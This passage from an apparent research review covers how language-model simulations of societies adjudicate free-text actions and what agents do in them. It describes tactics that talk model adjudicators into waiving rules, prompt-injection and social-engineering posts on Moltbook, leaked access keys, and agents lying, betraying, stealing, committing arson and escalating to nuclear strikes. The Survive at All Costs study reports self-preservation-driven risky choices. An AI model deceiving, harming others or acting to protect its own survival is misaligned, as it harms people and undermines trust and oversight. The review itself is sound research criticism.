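*Classic AI as Scaffolding for LLM Social Agents* (Gershman, 2026) presents EpisodeSim, a system that corrects such claims. A language model called the World Master keeps a ledger of accepted events and their effects, so an event doesn't become a fact merely because an agent mentions it. When an agent proposes to send a signed contract but no final contract exists, the World Master records "draft sent for review" instead. It would presumably turn Ruth's claim into a request to the bank.

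Repairing a failed action wastes less than discarding it and having the model write another, as Liu and Xiong's system does. However, a repair makes the recorded event differ from what the agent wrote, so the log should keep both. A researcher who saw only the repaired version would not learn that Ruth's model had made up the bank's decision.

### Keeping track of the world

All of these adjudicators also need a record of what has already happened. Gershman tested how much explicit tracking helps when agents propose actions in free text. The test used two scenes, a business lunch and a late-night hotel check-in, and ran each scene three times with each of three versions of the system. The full version tracked the expected course of the scene, obligations such as an unpaid bill, and what had to happen before the scene could end. The intermediate version did not track these but had memories,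 goals and a check for impossible actions. The simplest version gave agents little more than their roles, the premise and the recent transcript.

All twelve scenes in the reduced versions had a major failure, compared with none of the six in the full version. In the simplest version of the lunch, the agents negotiated exclusivity and delivery terms well but showed little or no sign of ordering, eating or paying. Hotel scenes often stopped soon after the clerk's greeting.

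All three versions recorded events and their effects, but only the full version used that record to determine what still had to happen. A simulation can therefore log every payment correctly without tracking which payments are still due.

The difference is large, but the test was small. It also favoured the full version, because the failures it counted were missing steps, unfinished business and bad endings, which the extra tracking is meant to prevent. Gershman scored the scenes with help from a model, and no independent rater checked the scores. Single runs of the lunch scene took between 221 and 523 calls to a language model, and the full version used the most.

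### Talking an adjudicator round

A rulebook only helps if the adjudicator applies it. In *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do so in a horror role-playing game that requires a dice roll when an action's outcome is uncertain and failure would matter. Their benchmark, CoC-Seduce, covers only the decision of whether a player's free-text statement needs a roll.

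Three language models wrote 5,376 statements involving 16 skills, such as climbing, picking locks and first aid. Experienced players checked the statements, 4,608 of which described actions that required a roll. Each action was written in four styles, and 22 models then served as adjudicators.

| Style | Example | Required rolls waived, average of 22 models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "I try to climb the wall" | 3.63% |
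| Omission (leaves out the risk) | "I quickly hop over the wall and succeed" | 6.78% |
| Authority (claims expertise) | "As an expert, I easily scale the surface" | 9.58% |
| Pseudo-logic (gives a plausible but irrelevant reason) | "Since the bricks have rough edges, I can climb up without difficulty" | 17.05% |

Across all styles, the models waived 9.26% of the required rolls on average. They almost never made the opposite mistake of requiring a roll for a routine action (0.08%). The waiver rate ranged from 2.84% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 21.20% for GPT-5.4, which waived 43.14% of rolls when the player used pseudo-logic. Newer models did not always waive fewer rolls. OpenAI's rate rose from 16.73% with GPT-5 to 21.20% with GPT-5.4, then fell to 8.38% with GPT-5.5. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 5 from June 2026, waived 3.61%, but stronger models have appeared since.

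The average also depends heavily on which model wrote the statements. The adjudicators made mistakes on 17.00% of those by Gemini 3.5 Flash but only 2.11% of those by GPT-5.4. Gemini's statements caused more mistakes even in the neutral style (6.71% against 0.34%), so persuasive wording can't explain the whole gap. Gemini's scenarios were probably also harder to judge.

Ruth's claim about the bank resembles an omission, since she declares success without describing the attempt. Based on these results, she might do better to add a reason, for example that the bank has forgiven larger debts this year. Chen and colleagues can't confirm this, because they left out Persuade, Fast Talk and Intimidate, the social skills that fraud and extortion depend on, since human game masters differ too much on them.

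If the pattern carries over, it will distort comparisons between the models that play the agents. A model that usually explains why its plan will work may succeed more often than one that only states the plan. A count of successful frauds would then make the first model look more dangerous, even if both attempted fraud equally often.

One possible defence is to have a separate model check each action first. In *CriticaLLM*, Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026) built a simplified version of Dungeons & Dragons in which one model checks each written action against the rules, the room and the story before another model, the game master, acts on it. They call the checker a judge, but it is part of the adjudicator.

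Berlaimont and colleagues tested the checker by requesting forbidden actions using 11 persuasion tactics, including begging, flattery, citing an invented rulebook, and inserting a data field that marks the action as valid. They used 10 prompts per tactic and repeated each 20 times, for 2,200 attempts per model. The checker refused most of the time. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, allowed the fewest forbidden actions, while Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, allowed many more, so a larger model is evidently not always stricter. All four models tested are now old, so the ranking is of little practical use.

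The nine experienced players who tried the game were less impressed. Six said the checks were easy to bypass, and five said the system tended not to understand what they intended. But most considered its rejections broadly legitimate.

Some rejections were clearly wrong, however. The checker refused to let a female character explore a dungeon alone because she was a girl, but allowed a male character to do so. In a simulation with a checker like this, female characters would take fewer risks, and a researcher who looked only at the events might attribute this to the models playing them.

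### Ruling twice on the same action

An adjudicator can also change its ruling when nobody tries to persuade it. Epstein measured how often this happens by replaying 378 scripted actions with the same dice rolls. The actions came from an exercise about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Each action included a stated chance of success and a list of pros and cons.

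An action succeeds if the roll r of a 20-sided die plus a modifier m is at least the difficulty d. In the rigid version, the difficulty comes from the player's stated chance of success s, in per cent:

d = round((100 − s) / 5) + 1

The modifier is the number of pros minus the number of cons, kept between −3 and 3, plus any adjustment for the player's resources. In the semi-rigid version, a language model starts from the rulebook's numbers and can change them if it gives reasons. In the free version, the model sets the difficulty itself and treats the stated chance as another claim.

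Epstein gives an example of an action with a stated chance of 60%. Under the rulebook, the difficulty is 9 and the modifier is 2. The die roll is 10, which the modifier raises to 12, so the action succeeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set the difficulty at 12 with no modifier, so the same roll failed.

It helps to combine the two numbers into a threshold, k = d − m, which is the lowest roll that succeeds. In the example, k is 7 under the rulebook and 12 under Gemini's ruling, so the two disagree whenever the die shows 7, 8, 9, 10 or 11. Leaving aside special rules for rolls of 1 and 20, the chance that two rulings on the same roll disagree is:

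|k₁ − k₂| / 20

The number of successes can remain steady even if many rulings change. Suppose a second adjudicator makes one action five points harder and another five points easier. Each outcome then has a 25% chance of changing, but the expected number of successes stays the same because the signed changes in the chance of success, (k₁ − k₂) / 20, cancel out.

Similarly, the panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's decisions, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the total number of successes rose by only 8. In a simulated town, such reversals could change who the victims of fraud are without changing the number of successful frauds.

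When the same model ruled a second time, free adjudication raised the share of changed outcomes from 2.9% to 15.9% for Claude Opus 5 and from 6.1% to 13.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Switching from one model to the other added only about 3 percentage points to this share, and nine games are too few to be sure of that difference. Designers who want stable rulings should therefore probably consider the rulebook before the choice of model.

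The rulebook seems to help even when the model departs from it. In the semi-rigid version, Gemini kept the rulebook's difficulty in 92.9% of rulings and Opus in only 16.4%, yet Opus was more stable.

The models' stated confidence did not help identify unreliable rulings. Panel members could say they were unsure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. Disagreement among the members didn't help either, since the panel's outcomes differed from the rulebook's about as often when members broadly agreed as when they disagreed widely.

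None of this shows which rulings were right, because Epstein had no correct answers to compare them with and no human adjudicators ruled on the same actions. A program that rejected every action would be perfectly stable but useless. Epstein runs a consultancy that could profit from wider use of these methods, but discloses this in the paper and reports that one of its four predictions failed.

The experiment kept the script fixed, but in a live simulation each changed ruling affects what the agents do next. As a rough estimate, if rulings change independently at the rates for Opus, the chance that ten in a row stay the same is about 75% (0.971¹⁰) in the semi-rigid version and about 18% (0.841¹⁰) in the free version. Two runs of a freely adjudicated town would therefore probably diverge early, even if the agents began by writing identical sentences.

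### Separating the agent's part from the adjudicator's

An action's recorded effect depends on the adjudicator as well as the agent. The log entry "Ruth defrauded the baker of 28 coins" combines an action written by one model with a ruling that may come from another. The written action is evidence about the model playing Ruth, but the loss of the coins also depends on the ruling, so a study of harmful conduct should count attempts and successes separately. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming expert whom Epstein cites, calls the adjudicator the dominant player because whoever decides the outcomes of moves controls the reality that everyone else sees.

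The adjudicator's influence is greatest when a conclusion rests on only a few rulings. One finding of Epstein's exercise, that a new generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work, depended on 15 of the 378 rulings. It occurred in 6 of 9 games under the rulebook and in all 9 under the panel, and the count changed every time Epstein reran a model. Another finding, which depended on 190 rulings, occurred in all 9 games under every adjudicator, and only one rerun lowered the count, to 8.

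Epstein proposes that studies publish an adjudication statement with eight items:

1. The method, including how far the adjudicator may depart from the rules and whether it may abstain
2. The exact model, its settings and the software around it
3. The text of the rules or rubric, and the order in which the adjudicator received the items
4. How often different adjudicators agree
5. How much of the final score, or of its variation, comes from the adjudicator
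6. How many rulings a human checked, and how often the human disagreed
7. How many rulings each main conclusion rests on
8. How often the same adjudicator changes its ruling in a second run

This list is sensible, but even Epstein's own statement has gaps. It gives no exact model versions or temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's output is), and nobody had yet carried out the human check. For free-text simulations, it would be useful to add a ninth item on whether the log keeps the agent's original sentence next to the adjudicator's version of events.

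Designers can also reduce the adjudicator's influence by leaving it less to decide. Epstein recommends that code handle whatever it can check, such as payments and broken commitments, and that a model rule only on the rest. In Ruth's town, code would keep the accounts and a model would decide whether the baker believes her. A researcher could then replay the baker's decision several times on the same logged sentence. If the baker lends the money in about half of the replays, his loss in the original run is very weak evidence of how convincing the lie was.

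## What agents do and write when content is unrestricted

Free-text actions carry two separate risks. An agent may do something harmful inside the simulation, and its text may cause harm outside it. For example, no real person is hurt if one agent poisons another in a simulated town, but if the model also writes out a working recipe for the poison, that recipe is as dangerous as it would be anywhere else.

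Harmful actions in the simulation and harmful text can occur separately. When an agent named Ruth robs the till by choosing option 4 from a menu, the log contains a theft but no text that could hurt a reader, so a filter for dangerous text would miss it. When she helps the baker with his accounts, the scene is harmless, but the model might include a real password from its prompt, which a judge that looks for crimes in the town would miss.

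Much of the evidence on harmful conduct comes from simulations in which agents both choose actions from a menu and write free text, so it matters which of the two produced each result.

### Deception and betrayal

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how the values of individual agents affect a whole community. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, plays all 25 residents of a simulated town. The residents work in three factories, use up about one unit of cash a day and die if they run out. Each day, a resident writes a private note about its situation, sends messages and chooses a main action from a menu: stay at or switch to a factory, explore, pay to bring a new resident into the town, or do nothing. It can also make a gift, attack another resident or propose that one factory absorb another. The notes and messages are the only free text, since all moves come from a menu.

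The town has trouble feeding itself. A factory with capacity C and n workers produces R units a day, which the workers share equally:

R = C / (1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6)))

The three capacities add up to 25. If 25 residents spread evenly across the factories, they produce about 16.7 units a day but need about 25. Combining everything in one factory would raise production to about 24.9 units. Attacking a neighbour is quicker. An attack between equally rich residents succeeds half the time. If it succeeds, the victim dies and the attacker takes all its cash. If it fails, the attacker loses nothing. Residents start with about 8 units, so attacking an equal gains 4 units on average, enough for four days.

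Zhang and colleagues varied the residents' values with a short paragraph in the prompt. GPT-4o wrote two paragraphs, one embracing and one rejecting, for each of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include benevolence, power, security and tradition. Residents given the paragraph rejecting benevolence were told to act "with indifference toward others' needs". In the main experiment, every resident received the same paragraph. In further runs on benevolence, power and tradition, only 25, 50 or 75% of residents received it.

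On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6, GPT-4o scored 5.48 on benevolence with no paragraph, 5.93 when told to embrace it and 1.21 when told to reject it. Both paragraphs moved the score in the intended direction, but the second moved it much further. The benevolent town is therefore close to GPT-4o's normal behaviour, while the other is far from it.

The main outcome was the average population as a share of the starting population:

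nAUP = (1/T) Σ Nₜ/N₀

Here Nₜ is the number of residents alive on day t, N₀ is the starting number, and T is the number of days. The population soon collapsed when everyone rejected benevolence or security, and it stayed low when everyone embraced power or stimulation. Rejecting tradition produced a brief boom.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how many residents the town can lose before it dies out, measured as the gap between the size at which its population settles and the critical size below which it keeps shrinking. The gap was 19.0 residents without any value paragraph, 5.4 when half the residents rejected benevolence, and 11.2 when half rejected power. Making agents less ambitious therefore does not automatically make their community safer. In one log, residents who rejected power cared so much about equality that they had little reason to expand, and the town kept declining.

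The researchers used GPT-5 to judge what individual residents did. It read the logs three days at a time and counted seven behaviours: betrayal, cooperation, deception, misinformation, power-seeking, self-preservation and sycophancy. Deception meant that a message contradicted the resident's own private note. The researchers checked 30 three-day windows by hand and found no errors, which is reassuring, but up to about 10% of all windows could still contain errors.

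Betrayal and deception both became more common as more residents embraced power (r = 0.87 for each) and less common as more rejected it (r = −0.87 and −0.97, respectively). These correlations measure how steadily the behaviours changed, not by how much. The study's measure of social capital, which simplifies to cooperation ÷ (cooperation + betrayal), gives a better idea of the size. It fell from 0.9 to 0.7 as power became more prevalent, which means betrayals rose from about 10% to 30% of cooperation and betrayal events combined.

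Power also correlated with cooperation (r = 0.67), which Zhang and colleagues find counterintuitive. This may be because the judge's instructions list "proposing joint attacks" as an example of cooperation, so two residents who plan to kill a third count as cooperating.

One log shows why the free text matters. A resident who valued power privately noted that resident R_0 was vulnerable, invited R_0 to join a "guaranteed attack" on somebody else, and attacked R_0 the same day. The menu choice records the attack, but the lie is only in the message. (Emergence World, another simulated society, has a similar gap, since its software recorded crimes but not lies.)

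The prompt used by Zhang and colleagues makes it hard to accept their claim that such behaviours emerge autonomously, without role-play or additional instructions. The researchers tell residents that cash helps them defeat others, suggest threats and requests to join an attack as possible messages, and mention that the information residents share may be true or false. They also order residents, in capital letters, not to act out of character. The experiment therefore can't show that a model would think of attacking or lying without these suggestions. The differences between conditions are still due to the value paragraphs, since the prompt was the same in every condition. Similar patterns appeared with a Mistral model, and for benevolence in a town of 100.

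### Coercion and abuse

An older study, *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024), gave agents no menu of actions. One agent played a prison guard and the other a prisoner who wanted either an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The set-up imitates the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which students played guards and prisoners until abuse by the guards ended it. The two agents exchanged 19 free-text messages, and no adjudicator decided what happened. The prompt told them not to narrate, so a guard could threaten violence but was not supposed to describe committing it.

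Five models from 2023 and 2024 produced 2,000 conversations. Mixtral and Mistral failed in most of theirs, for example by swapping roles, so the researchers excluded both models. This left 993 valid conversations by Llama 3, Command R and Orca 2. A classifier rated each message for toxicity, and OpenAI's moderation tool rated it for harassment and violence. Both respond to wording, so they might miss a calm threat to withhold food.

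The guard's assigned personality had the largest effect on the share of toxic messages. Compared with a guard with no assigned personality, an abusive guard raised the share by 25 percentage points and a respectful guard lowered it by 12. A rebellious prisoner raised it by 10 points. When the prisoner was peaceful, the guard's own share of toxic messages was 7 points higher than when the prisoner had no assigned personality. The prisoner's goal made almost no difference.

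Abuse also appeared when neither agent had an assigned personality, and Campedelli and colleagues conclude that the roles alone are enough to produce it. That seems plausible, because the word "guard" is associated with a lot of fiction and history. But every guard also had the goal of maintaining order and control, and the study included no conversations between equals. It therefore can't separate the effect of hierarchy from what these models would have written in any tense conversation.

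### Violence and escalation

Kenneth Payne's nuclear crisis games, described in *AI Arms and Influence*, produced the most dramatic violence, but the models could not write their own actions. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model chose a signal (what it said it would do) and an action (what it did) from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. It wrote its public statements, forecasts and private reasons as free text.

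Claude took an action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. These figures slightly overstate the use of nuclear weapons, because the list of actions ranks some threats above a limited strike. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, and only once.

The rules encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession therefore lost territory unless the opponent conceded at least as much, which may be the main reason no model ever made one. The scenarios added to the pressure. Gemini chose all-out war in a scenario where, according to the briefing, the side that struck first would probably survive and hesitation meant annihilation. Payne's games show that these models will escalate when a game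 rewards it, but not how often they would escalate without such rewards.

GPT-5.2 reached the limited-strike level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadline scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

Payne also presents the games as evidence of deception. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but exceeded them in 70% of cases at middle levels and 60% at high levels. However, the opponent saw each signal only on the following turn, when it could also see the action. A model might damage or exploit its reputation by sending a false signal, but it couldn't mislead the opponent about the move the signal described.

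To represent accidents, the simulation software had a small chance of replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one. In one case, this made GPT-5.2 look deceptive. It had signaled an "Expanded Nuclear Campaign" and chosen that action, but the software changed it to all-out war, so the recorded action did not match the signal. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began with such an accident.

Other recent studies of escalation also have models choose from predefined lists of actions. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), models choose one economic, one security and one political action from lists written by university instructors. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts the wargame by Rivera and colleagues and replaces its list of actions with one for modern warfare.

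*Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) simulates the Cuban Missile Crisis with models that play each side and propose their own actions, up to four per run. Over 60 runs, 93% of the paths ended in de-escalation, a much more peaceful result than in Payne's games. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the system selected each path by backward induction, which starts from the estimated payoffs at the end and works back to the best move for each side. The models' training data probably also included how the real crisis ended.

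### Rule-breaking

An agent can break a rule only if the simulated world has one. The town built by Zhang and colleagues has no law against killing, so even a murder there breaks no rule. A designer who wants to study crime has to write laws and, preferably, give someone the job of enforcing them.

Agents in the simulated prison could write anything, and half of the prisoners were instructed to attempt an escape, which was clearly against the rules. The share of these prisoners who never tried to persuade the guard was 90.9% with Llama 3, 68.1% with Command R and 47.9% with Orca 2. Campedelli and colleagues suggest that the models recognised the goal as unrealistic, though caution from training could also explain this.

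### Useful surprises

Much of the unplanned behaviour in these simulations is harmless or helpful. In the benevolent version of the town, two residents repeatedly exchanged small gifts to strengthen their bond. The gifts made neither of them much richer, but such ties helped keep the community stable.

*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes two other constructive examples, both from 2024. In GovSim, agents talk freely about a shared resource, such as a lake of fish, and then each gives a number for the amount it will take. The agents depend on free text to reach agreements about these amounts. Most models failed to sustain the resource, but more succeeded when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. In NegotiationArena, flexible dialogue led to significantly better negotiation outcomes.

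Published counts probably understate how often agents do something unexpected and useful, because researchers mainly look for problems. Of the seven behaviours that GPT-5 counted in the town, only cooperation is clearly constructive. If residents had invented a fair insurance system, it would have appeared in the results as a few more cases of cooperation.

### Is the missing menu to blame?

The prison study has no version in which agents choose from a menu of actions, so it cannot show that free text leads to abuse. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) compares the two formats. It tests how often a model responds with risky behaviour when its survival is under threat. In the main experiment, the model chose between two options. In a follow-up with 50 of the test cases, it wrote its own action and another model judged whether this was risky.

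| Model | Risky responses with two options | Risky responses in free text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.5% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 84.1% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 91.2% | 70.0% |

The paper concludes that the options have little impact. That fits the first three models, but GPT-5-Chat's rate fell by 21 points, and the margin of error for 50 cases is about 13 points. The average for the four models fell from 86.0% to 78.5%. The two columns cover different numbers of cases, and no simulated world responded to the answers, so the exact differences don't mean much. Still, removing the options did not make any model clearly more harmful. Chen, Wu and colleagues found a larger difference in the same direction for harmful requests to chatbots.

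Persona has a much clearer effect on toxicity than the choice of model. In the prison simulation, replacing a respectful guard with an abusive one raised the share of toxic messages by about 38 percentage points, while the difference between Llama 3 and Orca 2 was only 6 points. A study that assigns an abusive persona and then reports abuse has mostly measured whether the model follows instructions.

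The choice of model also matters. All of Payne's models had the same 30 options, but only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that GPT-4-Base escalated most in the wargame by Rivera and colleagues. It was the only model there that had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers. One model is too few to prove that this training reduces escalation, but the result fits the evidence that training softens characters.

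The effect of scarcity is harder to determine. Zhang and colleagues kept scarcity constant and acknowledge that it makes cooperative values more important for survival. The Sugarscape-style attacks described earlier likewise came from a test with no food. Doubling the capacity of the town's factories would be a simple test. Twenty-five residents spread evenly would then produce about 33 units a day and need about 25, so any remaining attacks would not be due to hunger.

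Other agents can also influence an agent's behaviour, though the evidence is mixed. In the prison, one agent's toxicity rarely helped to predict the other's next message, and abuse usually stayed constant or peaked early, so the agents don't seem to have been provoking each other. But an agent's own past actions may influence it. In *History Anchors* (2026), models read about three actions they supposedly took, then choose the next from four options. They are more likely to choose an unsafe action if the earlier ones were unsafe. If Ruth's memory contains one successful theft, whether she chose it freely or the adjudicator invented it, she may be more likely to steal again.

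*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses a method that could separate these causes. It fixes the first nine rounds of an escalating crisis, has the model choose from a list only in the tenth, and varies only the language of the prompt. The menu comparison suggested earlier for Ruth could be extended in the same way, with further runs that change only her persona, only her food supply or only her neighbours' messages. Until somebody runs such tests on free-text actions, there is little reason to think that the lack of a menu causes harmful conduct, except by allowing acts that a restrictive menu would rule out.

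### Text that can do harm outside the story

Harmful text in a simulation can do harm outside it only if it gets out, most directly when a person reads it. In a research simulation, the readers may be only a few analysts, but in AI Dungeon, a text adventure written by a language model, every player reads the output. Abuse can upset a reader even when both characters are fictional, and dangerous instructions can still be used if somebody copies them from a log.

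The largest body of evidence on this kind of text comes from a live platform. Moltbook is a discussion site, similar to Reddit, that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. People can't post there directly, but they own and instruct the agents that do. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine days of activity by 27,269 agents, who wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. The agents write free text, but Moltbook is not a simulation. No adjudicator decides what effect a message has, and the other agents may have access to real accounts.

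Keyword searches put 7.53% of posts and 3.50% of comments in a category called "harmful behaviors". A warning about a scam can contain the same words as the scam, so these figures measure how often the topic came up. A narrower search for patterns typical of attacks found 15,915 cases. Of these, 61.5% were attempts to inject commands through software interfaces, 31.9% were social engineering (manipulating the reader) and 3.7% were prompt injections, which hide instructions in text that another model will read. The study does not report precision or recall for these searches.

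Duplicates make the rates harder to interpret. Only 48.8% of comments were original, and one text appeared 10,637 times. At least 13.7% of the agents showed signs of coordination, such as numbered names or identical posts. Activity peaked during American and European business hours, which suggests that people were closely involved. A harmful post on Moltbook may therefore reflect instructions from the agent's owner more than the model's own tendencies.

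Some posts were dangerous regardless of who was behind them. One agent described a flaw in the site's voting system and included working code that sent 50 votes at once, which was useful for fixing the flaw but also for exploiting it. Other posts contained what looked like secret access keys. Zhang and colleagues found 572 such strings from 101 agents, at least one of them in the format that Anthropic uses. They did not establish how many of the keys worked, but a single valid one could give a stranger access to a paid account, and a search for violent or abusive language would not find it.

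They also report that attack posts received six times as many points as normal ones, but the voting flaw makes this figure hard to trust. The top post, titled "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 points, 27 times the number of agents in the data.

Agents on Moltbook also did unexpected things that were harmless. They founded a religion called Crustafarianism, with five tenets and a lobster god, and discussed government and trade at length. Posts classified as pro-human outnumbered anti-human ones by 21 to 1. But these communities were shallow. Nearly half of the forums became inactive within an hour of their creation, and only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted replied to each other.

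A connected tool can let a simulated agent reach people outside the simulation, as an agent on Moltbook can. If a designer linked a function on Concordia's simulated phone to a real email account, Ruth's lie about her mother could arrive in a real inbox, where the same words could deceive a person. A designer should therefore check what each function is connected to before letting agents write freely.

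Logs can also cause harm later if they are used as training data. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists model collapse (a loss of variety in models trained on generated text), bias amplification and security among the risks of training new models on simulated text. A log of Ruth's town in which fraud usually succeeds could train a later model to treat fraud as normal, particularly if nothing in the file marks it as fiction. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for simulation logs.

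## Recorded crimes and unrecorded lies in the Emergence World study

Most studies of simulated societies count either what agents do or what they say. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) counted both in the same runs. The models ranked differently on the two counts, and the world whose agents committed no crimes had the most confirmed lies.

### Five towns with the same rules

Researchers at the company Emergence AI ran five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents, for 15 days in real time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 controlled all ten agents in one copy, Grok 4.1 Fast in another, Gemini 3 Flash in a third and GPT-5-mini in a fourth. The fifth copy mixed the four models. The agents had the same names, roles and starting resources in every copy. The town had more than 40 locations, New York's weather, real news and internet access.

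An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies when its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs ComputeCredits, and each agent starts with three. To earn more, agents present their achievements to each other and vote on who deserves a grant. They can also ask each other for credits or steal them. With 70% approval, they can amend the town's constitution or permanently remove an agent.

These agents had only a limited form of free-text action. Their prompt told them to do everything through a catalogue of more than 120 tools, and the software discarded anything they wrote outside a tool call. Punching, stealing and arson each had a tool, and talking had several. The agents could put any words they liked in a message, diary entry, blog post or proposal. In this town, Ruth would use a speaking tool to tell the baker the lie about her sick mother, and he would use a payment tool to lend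 her the money. The log would record the payment as a payment, but it would record the lie only as something Ruth said.

The prompts also drew agents' attention to crimes they could commit. Every agent read that it could steal credits with a named tool, and that doing so was illegal, risky and might damage its relationships. The prompts listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore "influence", one of the needs agents had to maintain, then reminded agents that physical violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool told agents to use it "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which a model playing an angry character could take as permission. Some roles also encouraged such behaviour. The conflict mediator's role description recommended "physical confrontations", and the intelligence specialist's included the instruction "Take what you can".

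As in the Sugarscape-style experiment, the prompts may have suggested the crimes. But all five towns used the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain why the towns differed.

It is less clear whether the agents were forbidden to lie. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the prohibitions that every agent received, but they also say that the spoken violations they searched for break no explicit rule. The second account fits their published prompts, tool descriptions and five-article constitution better, because these texts prohibit violence, theft and arson but never mention lying. An agent that lied may therefore not have broken any rule it had read.

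### Crimes and survival

A crime in this study is a successful call to the tool for punching, stealing or arson. Failed attempts don't count, and neither does intimidation, although it also has a tool.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes | Violations per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 5.3 |
| Grok | 0 (extinct within four days) | 183 | 4.6 |
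| GPT-5-mini | 0 (extinct within seven days) | 2 | 0.4 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 0.04 to 4.2, depending on the model |

The totals for Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's announcement of the study, because the paper shows them only as curves on a graph. The announcement gives 352 crimes for the mixed world, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and neither source explains the difference. The table uses the paper's figure.

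The Gemini and Grok worlds each had roughly 46 crimes a day. Gemini's agents committed more in total, 683 compared with 183, because their world lasted 15 days and Grok's lasted about four. Grok's population was dying out during those four days, so its rate per surviving agent was probably higher.

Crime began in Grok's world within hours. An agent named Blackbox punched another, Anchor, with the message "Pay for that", and Anchor punched back in the same minute. About an hour later, a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and then stole from it. A theft takes all of the victim's credits, up to ten. Agents need credits to recharge, so stealing may have hastened the town's extinction.

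GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two recorded crimes, but this isn't evidence of good conduct because they did very little. They never voted, and according to Emergence AI, they failed to take the actions they needed to survive. A low crime count is much stronger evidence of good conduct when the agents are active, as Claude's were. Claude's agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and added 32 articles to the constitution. Of their votes, 98% were in favour, a level that Akkil and colleagues associate with rubber-stamping. Fortune (2026) described the result as a largely stable democratic society with zero crime, which is accurate if only recorded crimes are counted.

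### Two agents in the mixed world

In the mixed world, Claude and GPT-5-mini each ran two agents, and Grok and Gemini each ran three. Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 114 and 102 violations, together 91% of that world's total of 237.

Akkil and colleagues conclude that violations follow the model rather than the role. Their best evidence is Kade, the risk researcher, who committed violations in 0.07% of actions when Claude played the part in the mixed world and 3.6% when Grok played it in the all-Grok world. But the three Gemini agents in the mixed world had violation rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, so the model can't be the whole explanation. One of them, Anchor, committed only three violations, even though it was the conflict mediator with the instruction about physical confrontations. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports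 that Flora and Mira had declared each other romantic partners and set fire to several buildings, so they may have encouraged each other.

The study's most widely repeated finding is that models behave differently when they share a world with other models, which Akkil and colleagues call normative drift. Grok's violation rate fell from 4.6% in its own world to 0.4% in the mixed one. Its three agents in the mixed world committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions, compared with about 105 expected at the rate in its own world. That difference would be far too large to attribute to chance if the actions were independent, but actions in a feud are not. The drop may reflect the calmer company, as the researchers suggest, or it may have occurred because fewer neighbours attacked first.

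Claude supposedly drifted the other way, from no violations to three in 8,168 actions. All three came from one episode. After Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from Flora two times. The threat included the words "You burned my home twice", so the free text shows a motive that the tool calls don't. Emergence AI takes this as a sign that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, but one quarrel is weak evidence for that. Nobody in Claude's own world burned anything down, so Kade never had a reason to retaliate there. Claude might have reacted the same way if someone had.

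Kade's numbers can also be explained without learning. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude world. At the mixed world's rate (3 violations in 4,122 actions), we would expect 1.3 violations, and the chance of seeing none would be about 26%. That chance would be higher if violations come in bursts. But the other nine agents in the Claude world also committed none, so the agents around Kade probably made some difference.

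Crime in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime may have reached saturation or that the population developed some restraint. A simpler explanation, given in the company's announcement, is that seven of the ten agents died. The announcement also reports that Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Gemini's world lost no agents, so this presumably happened in the mixed world and removed one of the two main offenders.

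Some of the mixed-world figures need correcting before reuse. The paper lists 28 arsons by Flora in its breakdown but 56 in its account of the feud. It also counts Kade's threat among the 237 violations, although its definition of a crime excludes intimidation. Neither problem changes the main result, since Flora and Mira account for most of the violations however they are counted.

### Searching 70,489 actions for lies

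None of these counts includes lies, because agents had no specific tool for lying. Akkil and colleagues therefore used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge all 70,489 logged actions from the five worlds. The model processed the actions in batches of 50 and marked each one for violence, theft, arson, deception or hoarding. The review covered diary entries and to-do lists as well as conversation.

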